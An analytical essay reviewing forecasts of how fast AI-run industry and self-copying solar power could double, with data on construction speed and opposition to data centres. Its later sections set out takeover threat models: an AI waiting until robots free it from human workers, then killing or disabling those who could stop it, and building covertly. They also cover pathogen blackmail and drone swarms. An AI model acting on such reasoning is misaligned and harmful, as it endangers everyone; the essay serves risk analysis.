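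Davidson and Hadshar arrive at about a year by two rougher methods. One compares the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its buildings and equipment. They print these as $2.6bn and $5.4bn but evidently mean trillions. FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* gives the value added in 2022 as $2,281 billion in 2017 prices, and the news site Opportimes cites a Commerce Department figure of $2,650 billion, which matches the paper's 2.6. If both numbers are in trillions, the slip doesn't affect the result, because the method uses only their ratio, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing human labour, and that superhuman management could cut the time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a year or less.

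Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the robot industry that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive if it were possible at all. That raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. AI labour would make the robots cheaper to build, which lowers the estimate to about one year.

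The agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the factory method, and both calculations rely on the dollar values of today's output and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar also note that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. Doubling all of heavy industry in one year would be faster than any of these.

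### How later doublings could be faster

Binder's central case uses production methods that suit human workers and their wages. He expects considerably faster growth once those methods can change, even without new inventions. His central estimate is then a doubling time of four to eight months. Companies would no longer need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine made to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life.

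Some old methods would become attractive again. Since 1947, American industry has mostly saved labour by adding machines, and its von Neumann growth rate has more than halved as a result. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and less machinery might be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five. The savings on offices are fairly certain, but Binder is less sure how much cheaper the equipment could be, which is an engineering question for each type of machine.

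Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for accelerating growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to begin after AI has automated most mental work, since data on physical tasks is expensive to collect and factories take longer to build than software takes to copy. They divide it into three stages:

- AI-directed human labour: people do the physical work while AIs watch through cameras and microphones, advise each worker and coordinate whole projects.
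- Fully autonomous robot factories: robots and other machines replace human workers and build more of themselves.
- Nanotechnology: very small machines build a wide range of structures.

They estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might produce twice as much, better-run firms three times as much, and the number of manual workers might double as office workers lost their jobs. Multiplied together, these gains come to twelvefold, which they round to ten. The threefold gain for firms seems optimistic. Binder assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap between the best factories and average ones, because the rest reflects prices, location and measurement error. A tenfold increase in output would also need far more steel and electricity than existing mills and power stations can supply, so many more would have to be built first.

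Growth from robot factories could keep accelerating because an industry's costs usually fall as it produces more. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are one to ten doublings for chemicals, two to ten for energy, and about three for the whole economy. Computer chips are an exception at 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five for robots, and they assume that halving the cost of robots also halves the doubling time.

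The total time depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time is assumed to shrink. Nine doublings, which multiply a stock about 500 times, take nine years if each takes one year. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every five doublings, all nine take seven years. They take just over five years if it halves after every three doublings, and two years if it halves after each one.

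However, a machine that costs half as much may not take half as long to build and install. Suppose capital produces new capital at a rate r, and each new unit has to wait for a time L before it can be used. The growth rate g is then

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r at 0.85 a year and a wait of three months, growth is about 0.71 a year. If the machines become ten times as productive and the wait stays the same, growth rises only fivefold, to about 3.5 a year. The doubling time falls from about a year to ten weeks, rather than the five weeks it would take if growth had also risen tenfold. Faster growth therefore requires shorter construction times as well as cheaper robots.

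Davidson and Hadshar also extend their learning curves over a billionfold increase in the number of robots, to the point where robots would use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The resulting doubling time is a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the aggressive one. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the method is clearly unreliable over such a range. They instead treat days or weeks as the limit, based on how fast small animals breed. They also warn that a single type of equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest.

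### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States is more like the invented economy with 90 machines in the mills, because it has plenty of houses, shops and hospitals but too few factories that make machines and metals. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to reach the right mix. Binder starts with the present economy, assumes full automation from the first day, and looks for the fastest path that keeps people's consumption from falling.

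He measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, since everything else needs energy. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start small and the rest of the economy can supply what they need. Energy output grows more slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. With day-and-night operation, no construction delays and as much reinvestment as possible, energy output takes 2.4 years to double. With a half-year delay and half of all output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

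The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but taking some of it apart for materials would speed things up by a few months at most, because people are using most of it and a house contains little that a steel mill needs. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help either, because at that point growth is limited by how fast the machine-making industries can expand.

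Binder's model starts with an automated economy that a single planner manages perfectly. Real growth could be slower because investors would hesitate and make mistakes, or faster because companies might build many of the necessary factories before automation is complete. If output doubled every year from the arrival of capable robots, it would be sixteen times as high after four years, whereas in Binder's model energy output would not have doubled by then.

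### The dispute over chips

Automated factories need computer chips for the AIs that run them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares several ways AI could speed up its own improvement and finds that chip production probably has the longest delays. Some readers of Binder's series suspected that chips would limit the rest of industry too. Chip plants are extremely complex and take a long time to build, so money alone may not be enough to double production every year. The machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light could be especially hard to multiply. One reader suggested that the shortage might appear only at the fourth doubling.

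Binder replied that chips make up too little of the necessary capital to hold the economy back. If chip plants take longer to build than other factories, companies can start more of them in advance. If a chip plant took three years to come into use while the economy grew at a rate of 0.788 a year, investors would have to plan for almost eleven times the present demand. This would be expensive, but an economy that spends less than 1% of its output on data centres could afford it.

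The reply is convincing for an economy that has been growing at this rate for some time, but less so for the first few years, when companies would have to order the plants before anyone knew the boom was coming. Binder said he had not studied the chip industry in detail, and that there could be a bottleneck within one of the larger sectors in his tables. He also accepted that growth could be considerably slower if AIs need a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, though he expected that requirement to fall quickly. The shortage might be milder if robots can use older kinds of chip, which are easier to make. An estimate of how fast makers of chip-printing machines could expand would help settle the dispute more than industry averages do.

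### Robots in 2026

Robots are still far from able to run an economy. As of August 2026, according to Binder, the best systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could control robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. AI had advanced much further in work done on a computer, where it was producing original mathematical proofs and writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This fits Davidson and Hadshar's expectation that physical work will be automated later than computer work.

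Humanoid robot prices are already close to what the calculations assume. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. But Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, far below the numbers in the calculations. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, more than 20 million robots are at work about four years after full automation begins, and hundreds of millions after eight. The paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

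Binder thinks control is the main thing robots lack. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines operated by people have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, built structures under water and performed surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks, so robots may not need hands as good as ours.

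These examples show that well-controlled machines can do skilled work, but not that a $30,000 robot could work in a steel mill for more than 8,000 hours a year without frequent repairs. The six-week payback estimate depends on this. Remote-controlled machines have mostly done jobs that were too dangerous or too distant for people, where high costs were acceptable. Binder agrees that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not exist yet.

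### Why many economists expect slow growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, and objects that the analysis essentially froze AI's abilities at their 2023 level. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. Some economists who consider full automation reach similar conclusions. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research.

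*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that advanced economies struggle to sustain even 3% annual growth, and argues that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times today's GDP with current methods. Binder replies that past growth had to wait for new workers or new ideas, and an economy that manufactures its workers needs neither. His figures for oil support the point about resources, though, because they show that the economy would have to change its energy supply after one or two doublings.

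A stronger objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Economists have long observed that when machines make some goods much cheaper, the work that still needs people takes up a growing share of spending and limits overall growth. Binder answers with an example in which people still have to do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. By the same arithmetic, production could grow only fourfold if a quarter of tasks still needed people. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* suggests that a share of about this size could prevent explosive growth, and that it might remain if, for example, AIs were too unreliable to work without supervision. Binder points out that factories can multiply without robot lawyers or babysitters, so the share that matters for his calculation is the one in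 mining, construction and manufacturing.

Governments could also forbid or delay the necessary construction. Binder doubts that such rules would last, because a country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer than its neighbours. His calculation includes no estimate of what governments will do or when the robots will arrive. A comment accompanying a repost of Forethought's interview with him makes this criticism, that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

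After reviewing about a dozen objections, Epoch AI puts the chance that AI will bring economic growth of at least 30% a year this century at slightly above 50%. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in 2.6 years, about three times as long as in Binder's central case. Someone could therefore accept Epoch AI's estimate and, without contradiction, doubt that ordinary factories will ever double every year.

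## How fast energy supply and infrastructure could be built

In Binder's model of an automated United States, machinery and metal production double within months, but energy output takes years to double. In June 2026 he estimated that an energy supply designed from the start to copy itself quickly could double in about 16 days, roughly twenty times faster than his figure for ordinary factories. The 16-day estimate covers energy alone, and nobody has built such a system.

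### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to produce as much energy as its makers used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. If its owners spend all the power on making more panels, the stock grows by a tenth each day and can't grow any faster:

growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

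The doubling time is therefore at least 0.693 times the energy payback time, or about seven days here. It is shorter than the ten-day payback time because new panels start supplying energy before the old ones have generated as much as it took to make them.

Payback time also limits how fast everything that runs on the energy can grow. If robot factories could double every week but their power supply only every year, most of the new factories would soon stand idle. Using less energy per tonne of material helps only up to a point, because thermodynamics sets a minimum for turning ore into metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio. Getting closer usually takes more elaborate equipment, which needs energy to build.

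Binder used the same US industry tables as before to calculate how long each sector's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. Steel takes 18 days, electricity from today's mix of power stations 30 days, and oil and gas extraction 41 days. But if the economy runs on electricity from ordinary solar farms, power generation takes about 1.6 years, far longer than any other sector. This limits the whole economy to a growth rate of 0.48 a year, or a doubling time of 17 months. With fossil fuels, the doubling time would be about 7 months. Both figures assume that machines have replaced all workers and that companies no longer need the buildings and equipment that served those workers.

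In the fossil-fuel version, free energy would cut the doubling time only from about 7 months to 5.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### A solar system designed to copy itself

Binder chose solar power because wind and hydropower can't grow large enough, fossil fuels would run out and damage the climate, and nuclear plants are slow to build. He then looked for the lightest design that would work for one year. Most of an ordinary panel's mass protects it through 25 years outdoors. When the stock of panels doubles every few weeks, nearly all of them are new, so the material that would make them last for decades is wasted.

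His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over soil. Machines would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. It contains two perovskite layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. One layer absorbs visible light, and the other absorbs the infrared light that passes through the first. Thin coatings protect the panel from water and scratches.

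A square metre of the panel weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make, about half of it for the plastic. In a sunny place it receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight over day and night. At 25% efficiency, and with a fifth lost to dust, heat and other causes, it delivers 40 watts. It therefore takes about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

The rest of the system takes much longer to recoup the energy used to build it. Copper cables bring the current to the middle of each one-hectare field, where a converter raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. Modern converters use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a system that doubles this fast. Binder instead uses ordinary silicon, which requires a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy.

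Aluminium lines on steel towers then carry the power. For a given loss, the metal needed per unit of power rises with the square of the distance. Storage also reduces the amount of aluminium needed. Without it, a line must carry a large current at noon and none at night. Because losses rise with the square of the current, such a line needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium as one carrying the same average power steadily. At 1,000 kilometres, making that extra aluminium would take more energy than making the batteries.

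Storing energy in a material strains or breaks chemical bonds, and the strength of those bonds also determines how much energy it takes to make the material. Building a battery therefore tends to take more energy than the battery can hold, unless its main ingredient takes almost no energy to obtain. Binder chose iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron when they charge and rust the iron when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same capacity.

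One watt supplies 0.0864 MJ a day, so the energy needed to build each part can be converted into days of output. The payback time for a system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission is as follows.

| Part | Energy to build (MJ per watt delivered) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Wiring, converters and transmission | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.174 | 2.0 |
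| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Long-distance transmission accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 1,000-kilometre system's payback time. Without it, the payback time would be 4.3 days, and with 3,000 kilometres of it, 28 days. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the payback time of the 1,000-kilometre system would be 3.4 days, the shortest that better manufacturing could achieve without a change in design.

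Binder developed the design with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, and he warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. But he considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials and parts, so a mistake about one of them would not change the total much.

### Adding the factories and the delays

The 10.4 days include the energy that goes directly into the system, but not the energy used to build its factories. When a factory runs for decades, that energy adds almost nothing per panel. In a fast-growing system the average factory is only weeks old, so each panel's share is much larger.

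Binder estimated this share for 36 processes. For example, a cell for smelting aluminium takes about 2.6 million MJ to build. In a year it produces 810 tonnes of aluminium, which take about 62 million MJ to make. The cell therefore has to run for about 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy in the cell itself. Adding up all the processes gives a payback time that depends on the growth rate g, measured per day:

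payback time = 10.4 + 154g

The growth rate g can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, so the two conditions together give a g of about 0.054 a day. The factories add about 8 days to the payback time, bringing it to nearly 19 days, and the system doubles in 13 days.

Delays lengthen the doubling time further, as they do for ordinary factories. With factories side by side and robots always ready, most steps take hours. Refining copper takes a week, but the copper goes into thin parts that account for little of the energy. A field finished at sunset produces no power until sunrise. Claude estimated that most of the factories would take two or three weeks to build, and aluminium smelters up to five, because their linings crack if they heat up too fast. With these delays, the doubling time is about 16 days.

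| Design | Payback time without factories (days) | Doubling time with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 9 |
| Used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 10 |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 23 |
| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 16 |

Binder then added a delay of up to twelve days between each production step and the next for transport and waiting. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month for all four designs.

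The factories are probably the weakest part of the estimate. In it, most are one to six times lighter, for the energy they handle, than their present-day counterparts, and the trucks are 19 times lighter. With today's factories and supply chains, and ignoring construction delays, the 1,000-kilometre system with storage would double in 32 days instead of 13. Even this pessimistic version would double more than ten times faster than an economy running on ordinary solar farms.

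### What the estimate leaves out

All these figures assume that the system uses its whole output to copy itself. If its owners used half the power for something else, the 13-day doubling time would become about 21 days.

They also assume parts that nobody has tested for long enough. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but no company makes them at scale. The battery needs an iron-based catalyst that lasts a year, and so far researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. If that catalyst failed, using a simpler one would do little harm, lowering the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%. A film that stopped working after two months outdoors would be much more serious. Of the time budget, Binder has calculated the doubling time but not the time needed for the design, the experiments and the first working unit.

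Raw materials would run short only at a very large scale. The perovskite for a system delivering 100 terawatts, a few doublings above present world energy use, would require about 9 million tonnes of iodine, while known reserves are about 6 million tonnes. It would also require more caesium than known reserves contain. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and other perovskites may work without caesium. Tin would run short at several hundred terawatts.

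A fast-growing system would reach these limits soon. Starting from one gigawatt and doubling every 16 days, it would reach 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, in about seven and a half months, and 100 terawatts 40 days later. At 40 watts per square metre, even 18 terawatts would need 450,000 square kilometres of film, about the area of Sweden, plus more to make up for losses in batteries and power lines.

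A fast energy supply would not by itself make the rest of the economy double every 16 days. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have long supply chains and need advanced manufacturing. He finds their limits hard to calculate from physics alone. Anyone who claims that a whole industry could double in weeks still has to show that motor and chip factories could too.

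### What nanotechnology would change

Binder leaves molecular nanotechnology out of his design but considers how much it could improve the result. A nanotechnological industry that stores power overnight and sends it across a country still needs batteries and conductors. However fast its molecular machines work, chemical bonds limit how much energy its batteries can hold, and its cables lose power to resistance. Binder concludes that its energy supply would still take weeks to double.

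An industry that did everything where the sunlight fell could avoid those overheads. The thickness of its solar panels would then limit how fast it could grow, and Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they don't generate electricity, form large solid structures or send energy over long distances. So anyone who claims that nanotechnology would double a solar-powered industry every few hours needs a design that can do without these things or supply them with far less overhead than Binder expects.

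The limit applies only once the machines need more power than others can supply. Machines that started at one kilowatt and doubled their power use every day could draw on the existing grid for about 20 days before they needed a gigawatt, roughly as much as the largest AI data centres use. Nanotechnology could therefore grow very fast from a small start, and its owners might not need a terawatt to gain an advantage. But to outproduce the world's heavy industry, the machines would need new energy supplies on the same scale.

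### How fast people build now

Binder's factories would take weeks to build, but even the fastest modern projects take many months. A common benchmark is the 168 days that Binder gives for Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, for example in *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, a forum version of his first calculation. However, Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports 168 working days from permits to a finished plant, which is almost eight months at five days a week.

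Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 18 months to go from approval in July 2018 to operation in January 2020, according to Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory* (2021). City authorities wanted it built and helped with approvals and cheap loans, according to Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020). Tesla's battery factory in Nevada took twice as long to start production. Tesla later built a smaller battery plant in Shanghai that went from groundbreaking to operation in nine months, compared with 12 months for the car factory, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025).

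AI data centres are the largest recent case of companies paying heavily for speed. In September 2026 the largest in operation was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces its construction through satellite images and company filings. Workers began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June 2026, about 15 and a half months after work began. Its capacity roughly quadrupled in the last eight months of that period.

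A data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has since overtaken it, with a power capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the first land clearing there to February 2024, 32 months before the site reached that capacity. These are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80% of its power figures within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

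The speed of these projects depended on buying from a much larger economy. Casey Handmer, who runs a company developing synthetic fuels, told Patel in *China is killing the US on energy* that xAI had no time to put up a building for the first Colossus, so it bought one and trucked in power and cooling equipment. This works only while suppliers have equipment to spare. Handmer said in 2025 that buyers had already reserved nearly all the gas turbines manufacturers could make before about 2030. A self-copying system would have to make its own turbines or panels at the rate it grew.

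Builders have sometimes removed such a shortage themselves. Handmer's example is Henry Kaiser, whose company built a steel mill and opened a mine to supply it when his California shipyards ran short of steel during the Second World War. Handmer thinks the United States could establish a solar panel industry, from raw materials to finished panels, in two years or less if money were no object. He is a strong advocate of solar power and may be optimistic, but even two years is long enough for about 45 doublings at Binder's rate of one every 16 days.

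Slow construction affects Binder's doubling time less than one might expect. If every factory in his system took as long to build as Tesla's, 168 working days or about 235 calendar days, the same equation would give a doubling time of about 38 days. But as with chip plants, builders would have to start early. They would always be starting factories for a system about 70 times as large as the one in operation, so they would need to secure the materials, land and permission for all of it months in advance.

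Delays would slow growth more during the transition from today's economy. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, a one-year wait for new equipment lengthens the doubling time of energy output from 3.8 to 6.7 years if the country reinvests at most 30% of its output.

### Delays that need other people's consent

AI could remove many of the delays on a building site. Robots could work through the night, and better planning could get parts to the crew on time. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* suggests that large buildings might then take three to six months. Some physical steps have to be slow, such as heating a furnace lining without cracking it, but in Binder's solar system these waits last a week or two at most. Permits, land purchases and court cases can take far longer, and faster thinking does little to shorten them when someone else has to agree.

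Handmer says that new power lines in the United States, for example, can spend years in court while the builder tries to acquire the land. He expects large users of electricity, such as data centres and aluminium plants, to build their own power stations instead. Binder calculates that this would also speed up growth, since avoiding 1,000 kilometres of transmission cuts the doubling time with storage from 16 days to 10. But the users would need a site with enough land or fuel, and neighbours who accept the power station.

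Many Americans have recently voted against data centres in their communities. By mid-November 2026, voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres that year, and the results limited development in 46 of them (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Most of the votes took place on 3 November, when 41 local measures in ten states would have restricted construction, according to a CNBC count (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Reported concerns include electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), as well as pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

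The number of measures exaggerates their legal effect. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) covered 38 of the measures planned for the year. They ranged from complete bans and temporary halts to decisions about a single site, and nine were only advisory. Citizens' petitions had put 31 of them on the ballot, so the votes took place mostly where opponents had already organised. The votes are therefore poor evidence of what the whole country would accept, but they show that local opponents can delay or stop projects that rich companies want to build quickly.

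Builders can also go elsewhere. Binder points out that if one American state forbids the robots, the work can move to another. In a small example of this, the owner of Colossus 2 put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been to get faster approval. Projects in deserts have few neighbours to object, and a government that wanted the growth could change its rules, as Shanghai's authorities did when they helped Tesla.

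But moving takes time. By the head-start formula, if two rivals both doubled their energy systems every 16 days and one waited six months for permits, the other would have more than two thousand times as much new capacity. A permit delay that would hardly matter to an ordinary factory could therefore decide which rival led.

An AI or a government could also build without anyone's consent, but the construction would be hard to hide. This is because each gigawatt would need at least 25 square kilometres of solar film, and Epoch AI can already estimate a data centre's power from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment.

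## Organisms, new weapons and industry in space

If Binder's solar power system worked as designed, it would double in about 16 days. Many living things multiply much faster. A common laboratory bacterium divides every twenty minutes in a sugary broth. Grow by Ginkgo, a biotechnology company's magazine, calculates that one cell's descendants could fill an Olympic swimming pool in 23 hours and equal the volume of the Earth 20 hours later. In practice, the bacteria run out of food and room long before that.

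### What fast-breeding organisms prove

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that bacteria are a good model for self-copying factories, because bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines. They look instead at animals with brains, which can adjust their behaviour to what they sense. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If none died, two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Flies are weak, so Davidson and Hadshar give rats as a more cautious example. In good conditions a rat population doubles in about six weeks, a figure they take from a school biology textbook.

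Larger organisms generally take longer to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some real and some only proposed. The trend line is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with the time t in seconds and the mass M in kilograms. A replicator 16 times as heavy takes twice as long to copy itself, and one 10,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long.

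VBD Hub's *The Metabolic Basis of Ecology and Evolutionary dynamics* sets out the usual explanation, which is that an animal's energy use rises more slowly than its weight, in proportion to about the three-quarters power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only 1,000 times as much energy but has 10,000 times as much body to build, so building it takes ten times as long.

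| Replicator | Mass | Actual or planned time | Time on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory bacterium | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Fruit fly (egg to adult) | about 1 mg | 7 days | 6.5 days |
| "Auxon", a proposed self-copying machine | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months |
| NASA's lunar factory (proposed) | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's space probe (proposed) | 443 tons | 54 years | 15 years |

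Freitas and Merkle describe the three proposed machines as close to the line. They are close on a graph that covers nearly twenty powers of ten, but a tenfold error, which looks small on that scale, would ruin a time budget. NASA's figure of one year was also only a target, so it is hardly independent evidence for the rule.

The rule is even weaker for machines without a single body. The plastic film for a one-gigawatt solar field would weigh about 2,500 tons, and an animal of that weight would need 22 years to reproduce. Binder's fields could grow much faster because every hectare collects its own sunlight and many factories work side by side. Freitas and Merkle themselves mention a small LEGO robot that copied itself far faster than its mass would suggest, because it only had to assemble a few finished parts.

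Physical things can copy themselves in hours or days from common materials, as some organisms do. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes algae as solar-powered, self-replicating factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide. There is presumably a minimum doubling time, and *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) estimates it for any replicator based on chemistry, using only physical constants and some general facts about cells.

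But like the algae Binder considered, fast-breeding organisms can't supply electric power or form large solid structures. Trees form such structures but take years to grow. Organisms also can't follow arbitrary instructions. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a computer chip will run any program written in its code, whereas there is no "fruit-fly-readable code" in which an AI could tell a fly what to build.

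Doubling would take up the smallest part of the time budget for a useful microbe. One gram of bacteria dividing every twenty minutes would become a million tonnes in about 13 hours. The sugar to feed them would have to come from crops that take months to grow, so the bacteria have low closure and depend on farms for nearly everything. Someone would also have to design and test a strain that makes a valuable product. Controlling it could be difficult, because small replicators go through generations quickly, which gives them more chances to evolve. Freitas and Merkle consider them inherently riskier than large ones for this reason.

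### Destructive power and a productive lead

A disease can spread without farms or power stations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth unless societies had prepared substantially, for example by stockpiling protective suits. Such a weapon could work fast enough for almost any attacker. But it would kill the people who run existing factories, and it would not give the attacker any new ones.

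This matters to an AI because it needs electricity, working computers and spare parts, which people still supply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that people will have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Growing from 100,000 to the 20 million in Binder's model would take nearly eight doublings, or nearly eight years if the number doubled every year. Even that rate would require working mines, chip plants and power grids. An AI that killed most of its human workforce today would probably lose its power supply long before it had enough robots to replace them.

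This dependence may give an AI a reason to wait, but it is poor protection for people. An AI might misjudge how long it could keep running, or have a goal that doesn't require it to survive. A human attacker might not care about the consequences. Any of these cases could end in an existential catastrophe.

The dependence also ends once robots can run the necessary industry. An AI with a small but self-sufficient set of factories wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could kill or disable everyone who might stop it, because the doublings could come after the attack. The crucial date for this route is therefore when robots and factories could keep themselves going without people, which may be years before they could match world output.

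A weapon can also give its owner influence without being used. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that groups could use engineered pathogens for blackmail if they were reckless enough to make the threat believable. A government that values its citizens' lives would find it harder to make such a threat, since the disease could spread back to them.

### Drone swarms

Drones are more selective than a disease, so an attacker could in principle defeat a country with them and still use its factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, and concludes that someone could build them quickly and in secret.

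The space the drones take up is a poor measure of how hard they are to make. Building eight billion in a year would mean finishing about 250 every second, each with its own battery, motors and control chip. A factory that made 10,000 a day would have to increase its output about 2,200-fold, or 11 doublings. That takes 11 years if the factory and its suppliers double their output every year, and 11 months if they double it every month. An attack on one government or army would need far fewer drones, so the claim is more plausible for a coup or a regional war than for world conquest.

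Ukraine has begun deploying drone swarms that use AI to coordinate, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Cipher Brief. In June 2025 Ukraine's security services attacked several Russian air bases with short-range drones hidden in cargo trucks nearby. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) treats the raid as a sign that the threat of nuclear retaliation has become less effective at deterring conventional attacks on nuclear powers.

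The raid is good evidence that cheap drones can reach valuable targets deep inside a large country, but weak evidence that they could disarm one. Russia can also launch nuclear weapons from silos, trucks and submarines, and a flying drone can't reach a submerged submarine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a drone swarm currently costs much less than protection against one, so a conqueror would also be vulnerable to cheap drones.

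### Defences that could cancel nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons would make it hard for the owner of a faster-growing industry to dominate the world. A country with a second-strike capability, meaning it could still devastate an attacker after being struck first, can threaten a much richer rival. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Yet the United States can push Russia only so far on anything Russia cares about enough. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage.

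Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed three ways to do this in the same March 2026 interview. A state could destroy all of a rival's weapons in one strike, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival launches in return.

Destroying all the weapons requires finding all of them at the same moment. Submarines are the hardest to find, because they are quiet, they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but a rival can respond with decoys and jamming. Even netting over the roads would help hide missiles carried on trucks. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could be disastrous for the attacker.

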